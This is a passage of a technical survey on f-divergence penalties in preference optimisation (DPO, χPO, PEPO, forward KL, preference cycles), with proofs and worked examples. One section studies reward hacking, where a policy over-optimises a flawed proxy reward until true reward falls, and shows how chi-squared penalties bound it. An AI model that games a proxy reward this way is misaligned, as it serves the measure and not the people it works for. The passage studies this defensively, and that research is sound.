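If u is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), then f(u) = u log u gives KL(π‖π_ref), the penalty used so far, which this literature calls reverse KL. The function f(u) = −log u gives forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), and f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 gives a chi-squared penalty.

### The general identity

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extend DPO to many of these penalties. Their derivation uses Lagrange multipliers, but a balancing argument gives the same result. Suppose the optimal policy π* gives two responses a and b positive probability, and move a small amount of probability from b to a. Per unit moved, the expected reward changes by r(a) − r(b) and the penalty by β(f′(u_a) − f′(u_b)). The move could also go the other way, so at the optimum these two changes must be equal. Hence r − βf′(u) is the same for every response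 to a prompt:

r(x, y) = β f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ(x).

For KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, which gives the earlier identity. The term λ(x) cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, so the DPO loss becomes −log σ(βf′(u_w) − βf′(u_l)), where u_w and u_l are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses.

Solving for the policy gives π* = π_ref·(f′)⁻¹((r − λ)/β), with λ inside the inverse function. Wang and colleagues first write the policy as π_ref·(f′)⁻¹(r/β)/Z, but their theorem uses the correct form. Dividing by Z is correct only for KL, where adding a constant to the reward is the same as multiplying the policy by a constant.

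### Which penalties keep every probability positive?

The balancing argument fails if π* gives b zero probability, because probability can then move only towards b. Wang and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring π_ref to give every response positive probability, and f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero.

In all their examples that meet the last condition, f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. Raising b's probability slightly above zero would then reduce the penalty at an unbounded rate, which outweighs any loss of reward. An optimal policy therefore never gives a response zero probability.

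The table compares five penalties for two responses that have rewards 0 and 1 and are equally likely under π_ref. The last two columns show the probability of the better response under π*.

| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) | f′ as u → 0 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −∞ | 0.707 | 0.890 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | 0.849 | 0.994 |
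| Chi-squared | (u − 1)²/2 | u − 1 | −1 | 0.750 | 1 |
| Total variation | abs(u − 1)/2 | −1/2 or 1/2 | −1/2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |

The first three penalties meet the condition, and so does a one-parameter family between KL and forward KL. Total variation also fails the requirement that f′ be invertible, because its f′ takes only two values. At β = 1, every policy that gives the better response at least half the time is optimal under total variation.

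### When a probability reaches zero

The identity can fail for the chi-squared penalty, which does not satisfy the condition. It still holds at β = 1, where π* gives the better response 75% of the time. The two ratios are then 1.5 and 0.5, so f′ is 0.5 and −0.5, and the identity gives the correct reward difference of 1.

At β = 0.25, the ratios would have to differ by 4 for the identity to return the true reward difference of 1. But they average 1 and cannot be negative, so they can differ by at most 2. The optimal policy always gives the better response, and the identity returns 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If the worse response had a reward of −5 instead of 0, the optimal policy would be the same, so no formula could recover the reward from the policy.

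Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, give the corrected formula. Their paper is about maximising one group's reward while guaranteeing another group a minimum, but the formula applies to any reward. It assumes that f is strictly convex and continuously differentiable for u > 0, and that π_ref gives every response positive probability. For each prompt there is then a single number τ such that

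- π*(y) = π_ref(y)·(f′)⁻¹((r(y) − τ)/β) if (r(y) − τ)/β > f′(0),
- π*(y) = 0 otherwise.

Here f′(0) is the limit of f′(u) as u falls to zero, and τ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the chi-squared penalty this becomes

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, 1 + (r(y) − τ)/β).

In the example with β = 0.25, τ is 0.75. The worse response would have a ratio of 1 − 0.75/0.25 = −2, so the formula sets the ratio to zero. For such a response, the policy gives only an upper limit on the reward, r ≤ τ + βf′(0), which is 0.5 here.

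This can make DPO miss the optimal policy even with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy class. Suppose π_ref gives three responses equally often, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 0.5. The optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty is (0, 0.167, 0.833), but the corresponding DPO loss is smallest at (0, 0.202, 0.798). No policy can encode all the true reward differences, so the policy that minimises the loss fits them only approximately. The gap in the regularised objective is only about 0.002, but more data will not reduce it. Two-stage RLHF avoids the error because its reward model can represent the true rewards. So policy realisability no longer implies reward realisability, as it did under KL.

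### Every policy is still optimal for its own reward

The converse, that a policy is optimal for the reward it encodes, needs much weaker assumptions. If π_ref gives every response positive probability and f is convex and differentiable, then π maximises the regularised objective for the reward r = βf′(π/π_ref).

The proof uses the fact that a convex function lies above its tangents. If another policy π′ has ratio v where π has ratio u, then f(v) ≥ f(u) + f′(u)(v − u). Multiplying by β·π_ref and summing over responses gives

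β·D_f(π′‖π_ref) − β·D_f(π‖π_ref) ≥ Σ r(y)·(π′(y) − π(y)).

Moving from π to π′ raises the penalty by at least as much as it raises the expected reward. If f is strictly convex, π is the only maximiser.

π can give a response zero probability if f′(0) is finite, but not if it is minus infinity. In the chi-squared example with β = 0.25, the policy that always gives the better response encodes the rewards −0.25 and 0.25 and is optimal for them. The earlier equivalence between DPO and two-stage RLHF over matching classes therefore still holds.

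### Strongly convex penalties

Zhao and colleagues show that an f-divergence penalty gives the fast rate without any coverage condition if f is twice continuously differentiable and α-strongly convex, meaning that f″(u) is at least α > 0 for every u. The chi-squared penalty has f″(u) = 1, so it qualifies with α = 1. KL has f″(u) = 1/u, which shrinks towards zero as u grows, so it does not qualify.

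Their method fits the reward to numerical ratings by least squares and returns the exact optimal policy for the fitted reward, with no pessimism. (The printed algorithm adds the penalty where it should subtract it.) For a small enough target ε, reaching a regularised gap of ε takes on the order of

log N/(αβε)

ratings, where N is again the covering number of the reward class. A matching lower bound shows that, for some α-strongly convex penalty, no method can do better by more than constants and logarithms. The upper bound has no coverage coefficient, and Zhao and colleagues extend the result to comparisons.

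The proof studies V(r), the highest regularised score that any policy can reach under reward r. For one prompt, a fixed policy's score is a linear function of the rewards, with slope π(y) in the direction of r(y). V is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex, and its slope at the fitted reward r̂ is the trained policy π̂. The score of π̂ under the true reward r is therefore the height at r of the tangent to V at r̂. The regularised gap is the distance from V down to that tangent:

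V(r) − V(r̂) − Σ π̂(y)·(r(y) − r̂(y)).

This distance depends on how quickly the slope of V changes between r̂ and r, or in other words, on how strongly the optimal policy responds to a change in reward. Differentiating the identity with λ held fixed shows that raising r(y) by a small amount changes π(y) by π_ref(y)/(βf″(u)) times that amount. Since f″ is at least α,

regularised gap ≤ E[(r̂ − r)²]/(2αβ), with responses drawn from π_ref.

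The same distribution generated the data, so the least-squares fit controls this error directly.

For other penalties, the response rate shows where the argument depends on coverage. In the table, π is an unknown policy between π* and π̂, and u = π/π_ref.

| Penalty | f″(u) | Weight on the squared error at y |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 1/u | π(y)/β |
| Forward KL | 1/u² | u·π(y)/β |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/(u(1 + u)) | (1 + u)·π(y)/β |
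| Chi-squared | 1 | at most π_ref(y)/β |

Under KL, the weights follow the unknown policy, which is why the earlier proof needed either pessimism or all-policy coverage. If no ratio exceeds M, KL is strongly convex over the possible range with α = 1/M. This recovers the bound for greedy methods that contains the largest possible ratio. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon put even more weight on responses that the policy favours but the data rarely contain.

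In the four-response example with 100 comparisons and β = 0.1, if the learner selects the wrong reward, its policy gives the bad response 59.6% of the time under KL and 3.5% under the chi-squared penalty. Switching from KL to chi-squared also reduces the regularised gap from 0.60 to 0.035, and the loss relative to always giving the safe response from 0.299 to 0.017.

For a reward class with two members, a failure probability of 5% and β = 0.1, the least-squares bound requires about 93,000 ratings to guarantee a regularised gap of 0.01, no matter how rare the best response is.

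### Why coverage seems to disappear

The theorem compares π̂ with the optimal policy under the penalty, and a strong penalty keeps that policy close to π_ref. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty never gives a response more than 1 + 1/β times as often as π_ref does. At β = 0.1 this limit is 11, whereas under KL it is e^10 ≈ 22,000.

In the earlier example, π_ref gives the rewarded response A once in 1,000 samples. Under the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1, the best policy gives A only 1.1% of the time, so a learner that matches it still misses 98.9% of the available reward. Always giving A is optimal only if β is at most 0.001, which makes 1/(βε) at least 1,000/ε.

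The inequality that connects the two gaps shows how coverage returns in general. The chi-squared divergence of a comparison policy π_c from π_ref is (C^(π_c) − 1)/2, where C^(π_c) is its coverage coefficient, so

plain gap ≤ regularised gap + β·(C^(π_c) − 1)/2.

Guaranteeing a plain gap of ε requires β of order ε/C^(π_c), so the number of ratings needed becomes C^(π_c)·log N/ε². This bound again includes the coverage coefficient and the slow 1/ε² rate. But the data now need to cover only the comparison policy, even though the learner uses no explicit pessimism. This advantage over KL is the reason for adding a chi-squared term to the DPO penalty.

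Zhao and colleagues' simulations are consistent with the theorem for the regularised gap. On two-response problems, the gap under a chi-squared penalty shrank roughly as 1/n and did not vary with how well π_ref covered the better response. When they reduced α in proportion to 1/n, the gap stayed level as n grew, as expected from a bound of order 1/(αn).

Another experiment used 100 responses described by 20 features. One reference policy was uniform, and the other two mostly chose responses with the lowest rewards. The regularised gaps for the three reference policies remained different under KL but became nearly equal under the chi-squared penalty once the sample was large enough. In the MNIST test, the difference between the gaps for the two reference policies also vanished sooner under the chi-squared penalty. However, changing π_ref also changes the optimal policy, so similar regularised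 gaps do not mean that the learned policies earn similar rewards.

### Forward KL

Forward KL satisfies the positivity condition, but it controls over-optimisation less well than ordinary KL. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, π_ref produces the rewarded response once in a billion samples, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy under ordinary KL produces that response about once in 45,000 samples, while the optimal policy under forward KL produces it about 90% of the time.

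| Penalty | Probability of the rare response under π* |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.90 |
| KL | 0.00002 |
| Chi-squared | 0.00000001 |

Forward KL averages its penalty over responses drawn from π_ref, so raising the probability of a response that π_ref almost never gives has almost no direct effect on the penalty. The penalty comes from lowering the probability of the common responses. Cutting them all to a tenth of their original probability adds a penalty of β·log 10 ≈ 0.23, while the reward rises by 0.90. The policy makes the same shift even if the reward of 1 is an error.

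Forward KL does prevent the policy from dropping responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, π* gives every response at least β/(1 + β) times its probability under π_ref, or about 9% of it at β = 0.1. This fits the experiments of Wang and colleagues, who trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness and found that forward KL gave higher entropy, meaning more varied responses, than reverse KL.

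| Penalty in the DPO loss | Alignment accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 67.2% | 12.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 |
| Midpoint of the KL–forward KL family | 61.7% | 12.90 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 |

Accuracy may not fully measure quality here. GPT-4 preferred the Jensen–Shannon model's responses to the MT-Bench questions over the KL model's.

The shape of the implicit reward may explain part of the fall in accuracy. Under forward KL the implicit reward is −β/u, so raising a response's ratio u above 1 adds less than β, while lowering it from 1 to 0.1 subtracts 9β. Training can therefore separate a pair much further by lowering the rejected response's ratio than by raising the chosen one's.

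### Several reference models

A developer may want to stay close to more than one model. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies the penalty β·Σ w_i·KL(π‖π_i), where the π_i are reference models and the weights w_i add up to one. Collecting the logarithms turns this into an ordinary KL penalty with a single reference,

π̄(y) = Π π_i(y)^(w_i) / F,

where F makes the probabilities add up to one. The penalties differ only by the constant −β log F, so the optimal policy is π̄·e^(r/β)/Z, and the identity for the implicit reward holds with π̄ in place of π_ref. The paper also shows that the best score with several references is at most the weighted average of the best scores with each reference alone. This follows because one policy has to serve all the references at once.

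With forward KL, the weighted penalty equals forward KL from the arithmetic average Σ w_i·π_i, plus a constant. This average can differ sharply from the combined reference for ordinary KL. Suppose two equally weighted references give three responses probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). The combined reference for ordinary KL is (0, 1, 0), because a response with zero probability under either reference is ruled out. For forward KL it is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which includes every response that has nonzero probability under either reference.

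These formulas give the optimal policy, but not the amount of data needed to learn it. According to Zhao and colleagues, the sample bounds for several reference policies still depend on a form of all-policy coverage. Their own theorem for strongly convex penalties does not cover forward KL or Jensen–Shannon, and they leave other f-divergences to future work.

### General penalties with online data

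*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves fast rates for all penalties that meet the positivity condition, but its learner collects new comparisons during training. In each round, the paper's first algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and adds a bonus where the reward is uncertain. The bonus is the opposite of offline pessimism. The learner can overrate a response safely because it will soon sample that response and correct the error.

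The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a finite class of rewards between 0 and 1 that contains the true one. The regularised gaps over T rounds then add up to at most the order of

(1/β)·K_f·d·log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of rewards in the class and d measures how often new comparisons can still reveal something the earlier ones did not. For linear rewards, d grows only like log T. A second algorithm uses the derivative of f to decide what to sample, which avoids computing the bonus, and reaches a gap of order 1/T.

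The constant K_f is the largest value of 1/(u·f″(u)) over all prompts, responses and optimal policies for rewards in the class or averages of them. It is 1 for KL, and for forward KL it equals the largest ratio u, which is about 900 million in the example with the rare response. The logarithmic growth in T holds for every penalty in the class, but for forward KL, K_f can make the bound too large to be useful.

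## What does adding a chi-squared penalty prove?

The chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, while the KL divergence grows at most as fast as the coefficient's logarithm. Huang and colleagues use this difference to fix DPO. Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), penalises both divergences, and its guarantee on the plain gap requires the data to cover only the comparison policy. It needs neither an uncertainty bonus nor a convex model class.

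### The mixed penalty

Write u for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The penalty is β times the f-divergence with

f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 + u log u,

which is the chi-squared divergence plus KL. The derivative of f is u + log u, so the loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ( β(u_w + log u_w) − β(u_l + log u_l) ).

Removing the terms u_w and u_l gives the DPO loss. χPO also clips the difference inside σ, as before.

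The KL term keeps every response's probability positive, so the implicit reward formula holds, which it may not with the chi-squared penalty alone. The theorem below still holds if the KL term has a smaller positive weight γ, which changes the derivative to u + γ log u.

The chi-squared part limits how far a response's probability can rise. The ratios for a prompt average 1 under π_ref, so some response has a ratio of at most 1. For the optimal policy, the value of u + log u at any other response exceeds the value there by at most R_max/β. The largest ratio therefore satisfies u + log u ≤ 1 + R_max/β, and since its logarithm cannot be negative,

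u ≤ 1 + R_max/β.

| β, with R_max = 1 | Limit on the ratio under the mixed penalty | Limit under KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 4.9 × 10^8 |
| 0.005 | 201 | 7 × 10^86 |

Under both penalties, the ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference policy's can fall as low as about e^(−R_max/β). With the added chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy can therefore avoid bad responses almost as completely as under KL alone, but it concentrates much more slowly on responses that look good.

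### The theorem

Theorem 3.1 uses the standard set-up, with Bradley–Terry preferences, responses from π_ref and R_max at least 1. It makes two assumptions for the chosen β:

- Policy realisability: the class Π contains the policy that maximises the expected true reward minus the mixed penalty.
- Bounded implicit rewards: for every policy in Π, every prompt and every pair of responses a and b, the difference between β(u_a + log u_a) and β(u_b + log u_b) is at most V_max in absolute value, where V_max ≥ R_max.

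Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy π̂ satisfies, for all comparison policies π_c at once,

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max·e^(2R_max)·√(C^(π_c)·log(|Π|/δ)/n) + β·C^(π_c) + V_max²·e^(4R_max)·log(|Π|/δ)/(βn).

If β is chosen to suit a particular π_c, the last two terms are at most of the same order as the first. The comparison policy π_c does not have to belong to Π, and the coverage of π̂ does not appear in the bound.

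### The proof

The proof starts from the reward that π̂ encodes, r̂ = β(u + log u). Let ε be the root-mean-square error in r̂'s reward differences on pairs from π_ref. Because π̂ is fitted by maximum likelihood and the implicit rewards are bounded, ε is of order V_max·e^(2R_max)·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n), including the adjustment for clipping.

The change of measure then limits the average error under any other policy π to √(C^π)·ε. Since C^π is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, the penalty for π is

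β·(C^π − 1)/2 + β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The same coverage coefficient thus appears in the possible error and in the penalty.

π̂ is optimal for its own implicit reward among all policies, including those outside Π. χPO therefore does not need to swap the maximum and minimum, a step that requires a convex class in DPO with an added fine-tuning term.

Since π̂ scores at least as well as π_c on expected r̂ minus the penalty, the plain gap is at most the sum of two parts. Writing C_c and Ĉ for the coverage coefficients of π_c and π̂, these are

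bias: √C_c·ε + β(C_c − 1)/2 + β·KL(π_c‖π_ref),

over-optimisation: √Ĉ·ε − β(Ĉ − 1)/2 − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref).

The bias is the largest amount by which the penalised score can underestimate the comparison policy's value, and the over-optimisation term is the largest amount by which it can overestimate the trained policy's value.

In the second part, the error grows with the square root of Ĉ and the penalty grows in proportion to Ĉ, so the penalty eventually wins. The difference √Ĉ·ε − βĈ/2 is largest at Ĉ = (ε/β)², where it equals ε²/(2β). Dropping the trained policy's KL term, which can only help, leaves

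J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ √C_c·ε + β·(C_c/2 + KL(π_c‖π_ref)) + ε²/(2β).

The KL divergence of π_c is at most log C_c, which is less than C_c/2, so the middle term is at most β·C_c. Substituting the bound on ε gives the theorem.

Suppose ε and β are both 0.01, and π̂ always gives a response that π_ref gives once in 1,000 samples. The learned reward for π̂ could then be too high by up to 0.32. The chi-squared penalty for this policy is 5, which rules it out, but the KL penalty is only 0.07.

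### Choosing β

A large β increases the bias and a small one increases over-optimisation. The simplified bound is smallest at β = ε/√(2C_c), where it equals about 2.4·√C_c·ε. (For the tuned bound in their appendix, Huang and colleagues state a constant of 68, but substituting their β into the bound it comes from gives 96. The rate is the same.)

With R_max = 1, V_max = 2, 1,000 policies, δ = 5% and a comparison policy with coverage 2, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 81 million comparisons, with β ≈ 0.015. With 93,000 comparisons, the same formula gives β ≈ 0.43, and the bound on the gap is larger than the whole range of rewards. Both calculations use the error bound for the loss without clipping, which has the smaller constant.

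The formula also requires C_c, which a developer cannot calculate without knowing which good policies the data cover. Setting β = ε/√2 avoids the need for C_c and gives a guarantee for all comparison policies, but the bound is of order C_c·ε instead of √C_c·ε. At C_c = 2 the two bounds are nearly equal. At C_c = 100 the bound with β = ε/√2 is about 3.4 times as large as the one with tuned β, so matching the tuned bound takes about 11 times as many preference comparisons.

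A corollary shows that if Π consists of the optimal policies for a class of bounded rewards, a single β achieves the better rate for every comparison policy. That β depends on the true reward and on how well the data cover all the comparison policies, and the authors do not know how to choose it from data. A developer could train with several values of β and ask people to compare the results, but this requires judgements outside the fixed dataset.

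### The four-response example again

In the example with 100 comparisons, the learner may select a reward that swaps the values of the good and bad responses. At β = 0.1, χPO's policy for this wrong reward satisfies u + log u = 10·r̂ + k, where k makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving numerically gives k ≈ −2.51.

| Response | π_ref | Wrong reward | Ratio u | χPO policy | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
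| Safe | 0.500 | 0.5 | 1.87 | 0.934 | 0.401 |
| Good | 0.005 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.0004 | 0.00003 |
| Bad | 0.005 | 1 | 5.74 | 0.029 | 0.596 |
| Common but worthless | 0.490 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.037 | 0.003 |

The expected true reward is 0.467, so χPO loses 0.033 against always giving the safe response, while DPO loses 0.299. χPO's policy has a coverage coefficient of 1.9, compared with 71 for DPO's. χPO also raises the probability of the safe response, which DPO lowers. The KL part makes the loss slightly larger here, since it would be 0.017 with chi-squared alone.

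| β | χPO loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.498 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.299 |
| 0.2 | 0.107 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.138 |

DPO does better at β = 0.2 and above. The mixed penalty includes the full KL penalty, so at the same β it keeps the policy closer to π_ref, and comparing the methods at equal β can unfairly favour either one. With the best β for each method, χPO loses 0.022 and DPO loses 0.082.

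χPO's advantage over DPO is larger in the two-prompt version, where no single β works well for DPO on both prompts. With a million comparisons and β = 1/√n = 0.001, χPO gives the bad response only 0.025% of the time on the first prompt and almost always gives the safe response on the second. Its average loss is about 0.00006, compared with 0.0057 for DPO at β = 1/log n.

### Does bounding V_max assume full coverage?

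The argument that limits the optimal policy's ratios also applies to every policy in Π, with V_max in place of R_max. So no policy in Π can have a ratio above 1 + V_max/β, which is 21 for V_max = 2 and β = 0.1. The second assumption therefore implies all-policy coverage, which the theorem was meant to avoid assuming.

Huang and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the restriction has no statistical downside, because excluding policies with larger implicit reward differences never excludes the optimal one. DPO's policy class cannot be limited to ratios this small, because it must contain the KL-optimal policy, whose ratios may be close to e^(R_max/β). This is about 10^43 at R_max = 1 and β = 0.01, and β must be small to keep DPO's bias low.

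They add that a proof based on all-policy coverage would give a weaker result. Such a proof would replace ε²/(2β) with about ε·√(V_max/β). Balancing that term against β·C_c gives a gap that shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving the gap would take eight times as much data instead of four times as much.

This answers the statistical objection, but the assumption is still demanding for a language model. In the earlier example, every token probability in a 100-token response doubles, so u is 2^100, or about 10^30. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward is about 10^29 under the mixed penalty, compared with 6.9 under KL. An ordinary network can represent such a policy, so V_max is enormous unless something restricts the policy class.

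A two-stage version, χ²-RLHF, removes V_max from the bound. It fits a reward model with outputs between 0 and R_max, then maximises the learned reward minus

β·E[π/(π_ref + ηπ)], with responses drawn from π.

The small number η keeps the fraction below 1/η. Without η, a few prompts with huge ratios could make the average penalty on a sample of prompts very different from the true average. The theorem allows η up to β/(8R_max). When R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the largest allowed η keeps the fraction below 80.

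The resulting guarantee replaces V_max in χPO's bound with R_max, and |Π| with the size of the reward class. The size of the policy class appears only in a separate term, R_max·√(log(|Π|/δ)/m), where m is the number of prompts used in the second stage. A developer can shrink this term by adding prompts, without collecting more human judgements. Unlike χPO, however, the method requires reinforcement learning, and the bound includes its optimisation error.

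### A test on summarisation

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained it on about 93,000 comparisons, and had GPT-4o judge its summaries against reference summaries for 512 prompts. The table shows average win rates over three random seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
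|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The first row is the standard setting for DPO, and its difference is well within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or β is too small. In the two-pass runs at β = 0.05, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO kept improving before levelling off. χPO also stayed closer to π_ref in KL divergence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that χPO tolerates poor settings, but it gives little reason to expect a better model from a well-tuned run.

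The experiment also tests the theorem only indirectly. The ratio u made training unstable, so the authors replaced u + log u with u^α + γ log u, clipped the first term, and searched over two values each of α and γ. Their list of settings gives α as 1.25 or 2, but the text describes a search over 1/4 and 1, so the listed values are presumably 1 + α. If so, only the run with β = 0.05 and two passes used the theorem's formula, and all the runs at β = 0.005 used u^(1/4) + 0.1·log u.

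This change makes the penalty much weaker than the chi-squared penalty, though still far stronger than KL. Suppose one response has a reward 1 unit higher than another, and the other's probability is the same as under π_ref. To encode this difference at β = 0.005, the policy must make the better response about 200 times as likely as under π_ref with the theorem's formula, about 1.6 billion times as likely with the experiment's formula, and 7 × 10^86 times as likely with DPO's KL penalty. The authors expect a similar guarantee with a slower rate for the experimental version, but they do not write out the proof.

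The extra search may also have favoured χPO, because DPO has no α or γ to tune and the two methods shared their other hyperparameters. No one seems to have independently replicated the comparison. *SquareχPO* (2025) builds on the χPO loss to handle private and corrupted preference labels.

### When another model wrote the responses

The cancellation in the proof works because the penalty measures departures from the distribution that generated the data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) object that that distribution is often not π_ref. Their example is UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose output probabilities a developer cannot access.

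Suppose π_ref gives a safe and a bad response equally often, but the model that generated the data gives the bad one only once in 1,000 samples. The bad response is missing from 82% of datasets with 100 comparisons. If the learned reward is 1 for the bad response and 0.5 for the safe one, χPO at β = 0.1 gives the bad response 96% of the time. The chi-squared penalty does little to prevent this because it depends on the ratio of the bad response's probability to its probability under π_ref, which has only risen from 1 to 1.9.

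PEPO, the method Barla and colleagues propose, gets its pessimism from disagreement between models. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale for each prompt and scores each response by the lowest probability any policy gives it. The final policy is these scores rescaled to add up to one. A response that only some of the policies favour therefore gets little probability.

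Summing the scores of all responses is infeasible, so PEPO draws a response from a suitable proposal distribution, such as one of the trained policies, and accepts it with probability equal to its score divided by its proposal probability. If the scores add up to 0.1, PEPO has a 95% chance of accepting a response within about 30 attempts. Prompts on which the policies disagree need more attempts.

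PEPO's guarantee requires only single-policy coverage, and it doesn't require knowing the data distribution. But the proof covers only the tabular case, where there are finitely many prompts and responses and the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. χPO's theorem allows general policy classes, so neither result implies the other. In experiments with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, PEPO improved on DPO.

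### Chi-squared penalties and reward hacking

A chi-squared penalty can also protect against a reward that is wrong for reasons other than limited data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy reward that has a positive correlation k with the true reward on responses from a base policy, and define reward hacking as optimising the proxy until the true reward falls below the base policy's. For a single response per prompt, their main theorem is

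true gain ≥ (1/k)·( proxy gain − √((1 − k²)(C^π − 1)) ),

where the gains are the changes in average reward from the base policy to π, in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, and C^π compares π with that policy.

The standardised proxy reward equals k times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − k²) times a remainder, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, moving from the base policy to π can raise the average remainder by at most √(C^π − 1). The remainder can therefore add at most √((1 − k²)(C^π − 1)) to the average proxy reward, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

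In the four-response example, the wrong reward has a correlation of 0.92 with the true reward under π_ref. At β = 0.1, DPO raises the wrong reward by 2.1 standard deviations. This is below the allowance of 3.2 for its policy, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement. The true reward under DPO falls from 0.255 to 0.201, which is reward hacking on this definition. χPO raises the wrong reward by 0.94 standard deviations, which exceeds its allowance of 0.37, so the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.16. The actual rise is 0.21.

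This result does not assume a Bradley–Terry model, realisability or bounded rewards. But it assumes the correlation, while χPO's theorem derives the accuracy of the reward from the number of comparisons. This result also suggests a different penalty, proportional to the square root of the chi-squared divergence, with a weight that depends on k, which a developer would have to estimate without observing the true reward.

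Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea with online reinforcement learning in five environments. One was RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for the true reward. In that environment, with the best penalty weight for each method, the median true reward was 16.94 under chi-squared and 16.81 under KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the five KL seeds.

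The other four environments involve many steps. When the penalty applied to changes in the choice of action at each step, KL had a slightly higher median than chi-squared in three of them. Penalising changes in how often the policy reached each combination of state and action worked better for both divergences, and chi-squared then beat KL in all four. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action choices alone can guarantee a gain in true reward over many steps. They expect the two kinds of penalty, which are the same when a language model gives a single response, to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

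## What if no reward explains the preferences?

The guarantees for DPO and χPO assume that a reward explains people's choices, but some sets of preferences fit no reward. In that case, the learner needs a different goal, and the data must cover more than the policy the learner is meant to match.

### A cycle of three responses

Suppose the raters fall into three groups of equal size. The first ranks A above B above C, the second ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. Each group is consistent, but in the pooled data A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

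No Bradley–Terry reward can fit these preferences, because it would have to rate A above B, B above C and C above A. Each win rate implies a reward difference of log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the three differences around the cycle would add up to 2.08, but for any reward they must add up to zero.

DPO still returns a policy. If π_ref gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, then with unlimited data the fitted reward for C is 0.17 higher than for A, and the reward for B is 0.17 lower than for A. C has the highest reward only because it beats A, the most common opponent. At β = 0.1, the DPO policy gives C 71% of the time. With a uniform π_ref, all three responses would have the same fitted reward.

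Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, argue that preference cycles matter most when the preferences come from a diverse population. They also point out that Bradley–Terry reward models predict only about 70% of human choices correctly. This accuracy is weak evidence of cycles, because even a perfect Bradley–Terry model predicts only 73% of choices correctly when the rewards differ by 1.

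They compared two kinds of model trained on the same data. One gives each response a score, and the other takes both responses as input and predicts which is preferred. On the reasoning part of a standard benchmark, the pairwise model based on Llama 3 8B reached 94.8% accuracy and the scoring model 87.8%. In the other categories, the two models were within 2 points of each other. The reasoning tasks are mathematics and coding, where preference cycles are unlikely, so the pairwise model's advantage may simply come from processing the two responses together.

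### A winner without a reward

A general preference model only assigns each pair of responses a and b to a prompt x a probability P(a beats b | x), with P(a beats b | x) + P(b beats a | x) = 1. For two policies π and π′, let ℓ(π, π′) = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. It ranges from −1, when π always loses, to 1, when π always wins.

The minimax winner is the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

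π_MW = the π that maximises min over π′ of ℓ(π, π′).

In the cycle, a policy that always gives A loses to C two thirds of the time, so its worst result is −1/3. The uniform policy, which gives each response a third of the time, ties with every opponent. No policy can guarantee more than a tie, since any policy ties with itself, so the uniform policy is the minimax winner. If one response beats all the others, a policy that always gives it is a minimax winner, even if it beats each of them only 51% of the time.

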